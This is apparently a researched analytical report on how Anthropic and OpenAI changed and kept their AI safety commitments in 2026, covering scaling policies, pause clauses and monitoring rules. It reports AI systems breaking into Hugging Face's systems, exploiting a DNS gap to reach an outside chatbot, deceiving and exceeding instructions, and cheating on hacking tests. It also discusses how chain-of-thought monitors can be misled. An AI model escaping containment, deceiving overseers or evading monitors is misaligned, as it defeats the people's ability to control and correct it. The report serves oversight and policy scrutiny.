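In one, Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then hold back development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the safeguards are unfinished.

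In the other case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

The appendix contains one more promise, which involves no delay. If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it.

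These clauses leave out the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. In that case, Anthropic has no clear lead and its rivals are not all safe, so neither promise to delay applies. The same is true if Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are, and it concedes in the appendix that it will often lack this information.

### One release under three policies

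Suppose an Anthropic model crosses the AI research threshold in March. The safeguards won't be ready until June, and a rival plans to release a comparable model in April. Anthropic's obligations depend on the rival and on which version of the policy is in force.

| The rival's safeguards | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as those Anthropic is building | Wait until June | Wait until June | Wait until Anthropic matches the rival |
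| Clearly weaker | Wait until June, barring an extreme emergency | May lower its own safeguards, but must press the US government to act | May go ahead |
| Unknown | Wait until June | Wait until June | May go ahead |

The table assumes that no other company has a comparable model, and that Anthropic would not use the 2024 exception without knowing that the rival's safeguards were weaker. On those assumptions, versions 2.0 and 3.0 differ less than the dispute over them suggests when a rival is plainly careless, because Anthropic could have released in April under either. They differ most when the rival's safeguards are unknown, which is probably the usual case, given how little companies know about each other's testing. Before February 2026, Anthropic had to wait in that case, but now it may proceed.

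For Anthropic to go ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must approve the risk report. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to a danger its rivals have already created, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too.

The answer also depends on which threshold the model crosses. If it had instead crossed the one for helping amateurs make known biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply its ASL-3 protections whatever the rival did. Anthropic already has those protections, so it would not have to wait.

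### Revisions since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

In April, after readers queried the new text, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it states that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix does not require it. Anthropic described this as a clarification, and a company can indeed pause without a provision in its own policy allowing it. But the wording commits Anthropic only to considering a pause. A second April revision is a more substantial gain because it gave the Trust the power to demand an external review and approve the reviewers, so management can no longer choose them on its own.

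The May revision changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In February, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now a model meets it if it can replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold covers less destructive weapons but requires the model to supply rarer expertise, so it is hard to say whether the threshold went up or down.

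The July revision narrowed employees' access to Anthropic's risk reports. Under version 3.0, ordinary cleared staff were to receive the full reports. Now Anthropic must show the full text to at least 200 employees, a minimum that covers less than 4% of its staff. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to circulate in a fast-growing company. But an employee who leaves over safety is now less likely to have read the full reports.

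Anthropic has also struggled to say what it means by AI speeding up AI research. Since April it has defined the threshold as a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. In July Anthropic added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

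On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said that its current models had not shown that the threshold was met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold. Crossing it does not oblige Anthropic to stop, but does oblige it to pursue its security projects, log and monitor all critical AI development, study its models' behaviour systematically and publish the results for outside review.

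### The frontier compliance framework

The RSP is voluntary. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it cites as part of its response to laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The two documents need not match. Anthropic writes in the RSP that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere.

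The separation matters because SB 53's penalties may cover only the compliance document. If so, a regulator could not enforce the RSP, which is the document that journalists and employees argue about. Anthropic could lose its reputation for breaking it but would not be fined.

### Anthropic's reasons

#### A lone pause may leave the world less safe

Anthropic argues, as in the two-company game, that a company pausing alone loses its place at the frontier, and with it the ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence everyone else.

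Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing an unready model would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, while rivals' models add 5 points. On its own, a pause would cut the total from 6 points to 5. It would make the world less safe only if Anthropic's absence made rivals' models more dangerous by over 1 point, perhaps because nobody was pressing them to copy better practices. That is believable if Anthropic drops out of the race for good, but much harder to believe of a three-month delay, unless a rival uses those months to gain a lead that Anthropic can never close.

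Anthropic also acknowledged in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". If it had, the 2024 exception would have let Anthropic carry on. Williams and Freund answer that using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. That temptation remains under version 3.0, although the board and the Trust now have to approve the argument when a decision depends on it.

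#### Thresholds proved hard to measure

There is good evidence that Anthropic struggled to determine how risky its models were. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such studies finished. On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but conceded that this was becoming increasingly hard to rule out with confidence.

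The difficulty is real, but it doesn't obviously justify dropping the pause. When Anthropic was unsure about biological weapons in 2025, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and by its own account the burden was reasonable. It could have kept that rule, but two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, it removed the entry-level researcher threshold and with it the duty to write a case that the risks were acceptable. It had published a report on that model's sabotage risk anyway. Version 3.0 also relies on thresholds, and Anthropic has already rewritten the one for AI research twice.

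A related reason has held up better. Williams and Freund note that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a very expensive upgrade or a pause. In November Anthropic relied partly on forecasts to declare that it had crossed the AI research threshold, when it could have waited for proof. This may show that the new policy makes candour easier. But it does so by reducing the consequences of a declaration, and outsiders can't check the forecasts because Anthropic has not published them.

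#### Regulation did not come

Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models became really dangerous, governments would be helping with safeguards that no company can manage alone. In February it wrote that safety had yet to gain much support in Washington, which was fair. Its best example of a safeguard too big for one company is SL5, the top security level defined by RAND, an American research institute. SL5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, and RAND calls it "currently not possible".

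However, the protection that Anthropic moved into its advice to the industry was SL4, one level below SL5. That SL5 is impossible doesn't establish that SL4 is too. On the lack of regulation, Williams and Freund argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for stronger rules.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside each company and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Anthropic has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

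### Was it a broken promise?

Critics accused Anthropic of bad faith as well as bad policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For instance, someone might have taken a job there believing that it would stop if it had to. Some outsiders have said that Anthropic employees assured them the policy was binding. Private assurances are hard to check, and an employee could have given one sincerely, since the first page of version 2.2 described the policy as a commitment and the exception appeared only in a footnote.

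Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had specifically said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself so that it could not give in later.

Karnofsky is right about the wording. There is no public evidence that Anthropic released a model when the old policy required a pause, and it changed the rule openly and explained why. But a pause is worth promising in advance because a company may not want one when the time comes. If it can withdraw the promise as that time approaches, outsiders learn only what it intends today. Anthropic also benefited while people believed the promise was binding. Williams and Freund, who largely accept the reasons for the change,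 say the company gave people that impression and failed to correct it.

Anthropic could also drop the new promises. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them. The board must consult the Trust, but the policy doesn't give the Trust a veto.

### What the change gained and lost

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and grew more positive as they studied it. They value the risk reports most, because a model can be dangerous inside a company before any customer uses it, and no other frontier developer explained its decisions in such a structured way. They most regret the loss of the promise to pause. Breaking that public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while keeping it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the danger serious. Anthropic will not face the same reaction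 if it reports that a risk is unacceptable and then justifies a release. They also worry that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted frameworks like the RSP may copy the retreat without the reporting.

They conclude that Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because they think honesty is better than a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic could also have promised a delay of limited length, say two months, whatever its rivals did. That would have set the company back far less than an open-ended pause, and outsiders could have checked whether it kept the promise.

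In November Anthropic did something similar without having promised to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down on its own.

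The delay weakens the case against a company pausing alone, at least briefly. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors clearly did not panic. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether it has made enough progress to resume.

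## What has OpenAI done with its safety promises?

OpenAI slowed its own work several times in the second half of 2026. It paused training twice and cancelled the release of a major model. Most of these steps followed an incident, and OpenAI wrote several of its current rules only after it had needed them. It had failed to keep its best-known earlier promise, which was to give safety researchers a fifth of its computing power.

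### The computing power promised in 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team received much less, all of it from the regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. A *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

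OpenAI had not settled how to calculate the 20%. According to one of Fortune's sources, the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the team would have received 20 units in the first year under the first interpretation and 5 under the second, and could have received as little as 1 or 2 under the third.

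OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months into its four-year pledge, when the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, wrote that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. Because these events date from 2024, they are poor evidence of how OpenAI divides its computing power today.

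### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI's safety framework has lasted longer. The latest version appears to be the *Preparedness Framework* dated 15 April 2025. In it, the company tracks three abilities that could lead to "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each ability has two thresholds.

| Ability | High | Critical |
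|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems on its own, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
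| Improving AI | Is worth as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Does research at a superhuman level, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for months on end |

OpenAI must secure a model rated High while building it. For biology and hacking, it must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. But OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, so its rule in all three areas was to "halt further development" until it had.

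OpenAI first runs automated tests on a model. An internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and judges the safeguards. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject it, and the board's safety committee oversees the decision. The group is supposed to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible for a company that releases models often, but it gives the group a reason to consider the launch when judging the danger.

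The 2025 revision also narrowed what OpenAI tracks. The company moved political persuasion to its other policies and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics that have no thresholds.

### The clause about careless rivals

The same revision lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in an area if a rival releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support this.

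This resembles the exception that Anthropic added to its own policy in 2024, except that OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless company's. That is a weak limit if the other company is careless enough. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95 of every 100 attempts at misuse and a rival's blocked 60, OpenAI could drop to 61 and still be more protective. It would have to argue that the change added little to the overall risk, but that is easier to argue the more danger the rival has already created.

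There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause. But rivals can still influence its decisions, because the Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has not promised to announce when this changes the result.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. If so, the company could owe millions of dollars under SB 53. OpenAI denied the claim. OpenAI's legal compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, applies the company's risk procedures to models it has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. A regulator relying on this document might therefore have little say over training,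 where OpenAI made most of its changes in 2026.

### What OpenAI held back in 2026

| Step | How long it lasted | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause of some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Mainly the Hugging Face break-in |
| Limits on work with the model Astra | From 7 August; release on 3 September | The Preparedness Framework |
| Hold on the largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
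| Pause of training and testing for the strongest models | 20 September to 1 October | A model reaching the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI has not released it | Poor results in safety tests |

#### The August pause

After one of its research models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it meant to release. The Preparedness Framework did not clearly require this. OpenAI announced the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August, after it had ended, so outsiders could not check it while it lasted.

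OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that monitoring requires additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. That is a substantial expense, but it pays for supervising models rather than for the kind of research OpenAI promised to fund in 2023. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported a spokesperson's statement that the company would not pass the cost directly to customers. The article also predicted longer waits between releases.

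The monitors depend partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Fortune (2026) objected that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims, according to research by Anthropic and others. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. OpenAI also uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, so the system might still catch a model whose chain of thought is misleading.

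In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause because its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that answer, and three months later it delayed its own next generation of models. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping.

#### Did OpenAI halt work on Astra?

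Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI slowing down because of a rule it had already written. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the unreleased model. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

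But the framework required a halt. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. In its defence, OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. The required halt also lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and it could say it did so in that same announcement.

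The second defence exposes a flaw in the rule, because if OpenAI can end a halt by writing its own standard, it can make the halt as short as it likes. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, which would have given outsiders a standard to check Astra against. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

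In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after raising the alarm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly released.

OpenAI did publish some evidence. In tests designed to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Still, OpenAI's other filters would have to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra didn't refuse, and OpenAI both designed the tests and decided what counted as passing. It also initially limited access to Astra's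 most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

#### The training run of 28 August

OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. *Path to Astra* instead says that the company restarted a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra that day, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The two accounts probably describe the same event, since OpenAI had called the run "planned" ten days earlier and might have barely started it.

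On either account, the hold ended before Astra went on sale. OpenAI kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, but it restarted its largest run under requirements it had written that summer, and it alone judged whether it had met them.

#### The September pause

The new controls failed, at least partly, within weeks, going by the dates in 日本時事新聞's news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). On 20 September, an AI agent was working on a training task that involved searching for information. It found a gap in the settings of its environment's DNS, the system that translates web addresses into machine addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot.

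OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began checking it three minutes later. OpenAI then took about two and a half hours to stop the work. In August it had said that it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, OpenAI missed its own deadline by about two hours.

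OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks at two independent layers. An incident prompted this pause too, but the harm seems to have been slight, and eleven days is a long time to stop the company's most important work. OpenAI has not said how much the pause cost.

#### The model OpenAI shelved

During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. The *Wall Street Journal* had first reported the news earlier that day.

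OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra came from test results rather than an accident, so it is better evidence of caution than either pause. In August OpenAI had said it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for deception alone, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would have released one that did slightly better.

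OpenAI gave up something valuable when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help, which is much of what business customers pay for. OpenAI's revenue was flat in the two months that followed, though the *Journal*'s sources mostly blamed a later model. But businesses don't want an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions, so releasing Astra could have driven away customers and damaged OpenAI's reputation for safety. The decision therefore doesn't establish that the company would put safety first when it conflicts with commercial interests.

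The wait was also short. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a safety document dated 26 October for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series, and the company also released GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Customers therefore waited at most two months past the planned date for a new flagship, the model that disappointed them.

### The rules OpenAI has now

On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Aviation and nuclear power companies already write them. OpenAI now thinks a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally that documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and was still working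 on a framework to turn its guidelines into rules.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is more definite. 日本時事新聞 describes a three-stage process in which a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model without internet access. It doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Research can also involve much larger groups of agents than customers would use. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

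Before employees may use a model, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions, partly by replaying records of earlier work by the company's coding agents. If the model passes, employees may use it for their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk, and it then watches for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

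OpenAI requires more tests before public release, including outside tests for the most capable models. It also goes back over the alerts from the period of internal use. After release, it searches for dangerous users across multiple accounts, which can reveal a pattern that a single conversation would not.

OpenAI can now stop research jobs much faster as well. A central system called Control Room cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, whether or not the researcher's own program has an off switch. If Control Room fails, output from frontier research jobs stops too. The faster cutoff would help in an incident like September's only if staff gave the order promptly. The reports don't establish how much of those two and a half hours staff spent deciding rather than carrying out the decision.

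These rules are better than what OpenAI had in July, because they apply before anything goes wrong and cover models that the public never sees. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient. But the Safety Advisory Group only sometimes checks the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee supervises. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident, but if colleagues disagree, the advisory group decides.

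Outsiders have only just begun to work inside OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that will examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models.

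## Is deployment outrunning safety work?

The question can mean at least three things, and each has its own answer.

1. Do the companies loosen their promises faster than they keep them?
2. Do they release models before finishing the safeguards they themselves called necessary?
3. Are models becoming more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them?

A company can do well on the second and badly on the third, for instance if it can't control a model and withholds it from customers but still uses it internally. By late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI were close to that position.

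### Nathan Calvin's list

In October 2026 journalists obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought Anthropic's defence of the bill missed the point, and he listed nine company actions that fit poorly with its reputation for caution. Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The table gives Calvin's items and Amodei's answers, based on Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

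| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| An in-house team designing chips | Ordinary business |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
| Huge internal use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business |
| Dropping the promise to pause from the RSP | Defends it as necessary flexibility |
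| A weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | Defends it as necessary flexibility |
| A letter to Congress blaming break-ins by Claude on a misconfiguration | Could have handled it better |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have handled it better |
| The draft bill | Could have handled it better |

Amodei's defense of the chips and the contracts is fair, since any company selling AI on this scale needs both. He also pointed out that all four "ordinary" items came before his September call for a slowdown. But the two items about AI research are harder to dismiss, because in September he had named AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI as a main reason to slow down, and Anthropic was using Claude for that work.

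All three items he conceded concern what Anthropic told the government or the public about policy and risk, and the company's strategy depends on governments trusting what it tells them.

Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden parts of state AI law and let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and promised to revise the text on state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He added that an evaluator chosen by the company would probably be the government's only source of information inside it. To him, this looked like Anthropic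 putting its business interests first. Six weeks later, Amodei argued that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, so the criticism seems to have changed at least his stated position.

### Amodei's nine decisions

Amodei acknowledged that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for every decision on his list. The right-hand column below gives a guess at one for each decision, some more plausible than others.

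| Amodei's item | A commercial reason that might also explain it |
|---|---|
| Backing SB 53 and other state AI laws | The laws bind rivals too |
| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Avoiding blame for an attack |
| Keeping Mythos-class models off general sale until June | Avoiding blame for hacking |
| Calling for stronger regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Rules could hold back rivals |
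| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | The loyalty of users and staff |
| Supporting export controls | Slower Chinese competitors |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Making Claude harder to copy |
| Publishing long reports on its models | Trust among business customers |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Goodwill ahead of the listing |

A costly decision is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do for safety alone if the company also had another reason to make it. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions were expensive and doesn't think any was a "nefarious" scheme. But he thinks other considerations, some of them invisible to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of them.

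#### The Pentagon's terms

The most public item on the list is Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk.

The contract was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. The Defense Department announced it in July 2025 with a ceiling of $200 million, about four days of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate. The label was a much bigger threat because it could scare away companies that do business with the government.

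Anthropic also gained from refusing. Some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in protest at OpenAI's military deal, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the following quarter. If it had accepted the terms, employees who had joined for the mission might have left. In hindsight the refusal may have done Anthropic little or no harm, but it could not have counted on that in February, when the government was threatening it. Anthropic's position has also been fairly consistent. In June Amodei proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

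There is good evidence that Anthropic will refuse to let a powerful customer use a model in certain ways. But refusing a use is different from delaying a model, and Anthropic was willing to keep selling Claude to the military for other purposes.

### Are promises loosening faster than the companies keep them?

Anthropic has weakened the promises that could have stopped it from training or releasing a model, above all the promise to pause, but it has done better at keeping its promises to show outsiders what it is doing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Published findings followed in only two months. Anthropic agreed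 in October to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and METR published findings in November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Anthropic has not gone as far with its newest restriction on itself. On 30 November Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, but Anthropic will wait 14 days. He calls this an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait.

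The wait will slow Anthropic down by much less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did. In 14 days with the old model, the researchers would do work that would take 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by a little over two days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. After seeing the details, he changed the 50 to 85. Even if dangerous capability is six generations of Claude away, which he considers optimistic, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

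OpenAI has a worse record on its older promises than Anthropic. It did not deliver the computing power it pledged in 2023, and its current principles no longer include its promise to stop and assist a safer rival. Since August 2026 it has instead written stricter rules, but its record of following them is mixed so far. In September, for example, it took about two and a half hours to stop a runaway agent.

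Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made another promise on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Altman wrote that OpenAI would prefer no superintelligence to one that takes the future out of human hands, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. Nobody could hold OpenAI to this unless it said how it would recognise when a superintelligence would take that control away. Altman and Brockman also proposed that developers prove their safeguards sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already contained a similar rule, and when Astra approached the threshold in August, the company let part of the work continue.

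### Do models go on sale before the safeguards are ready?

There is less evidence of this than the criticism of the companies might lead one to expect.

#### The Mythos delay

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at hacking, in February 2026. Constantin, citing Amodei's post, reported that Anthropic did not release them generally until June, when stronger protections against misuse for hacking were in place. Until then, it gave access only to a few partners who protect computer systems against attack. A careful company would do this, and no rule in the RSP clearly required it.

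Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", which is plausible. In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. By that measure, Anthropic led its Chinese rivals for about eight months, and Mythos was not on general sale for four of them. Nobody outside the company can put a dollar figure on the loss, though, and Anthropic's revenue still grew fast.

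Other motives probably played a part. If criminals had used Mythos to attack a hospital or a bank in March, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and a furious government, in the middle of its dispute with the Pentagon and a few months before it filed to sell shares. Giving defenders access first also won it powerful allies. A shortage of computing power might have made a wide release difficult in any case, since Anthropic has admitted that it underestimated its needs, but there is no direct evidence that this affected Mythos.

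Amodei described a delay in selling Mythos. Anthropic could still use the model in its own research, where a more capable model is very useful. A company can withhold a model from customers for four months without losing much time in building the next one.

The launch left open whether the safeguards were good enough. Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). Mowshowitz wants the government to have such a power but thought it acted in a terribly ad hoc way. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic released the models too early.

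#### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI can also say that it waited for its safeguards before releasing Astra, although it was still deciding which safeguards would be sufficient while it prepared the model for release. Its later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that its tests can stop a launch.

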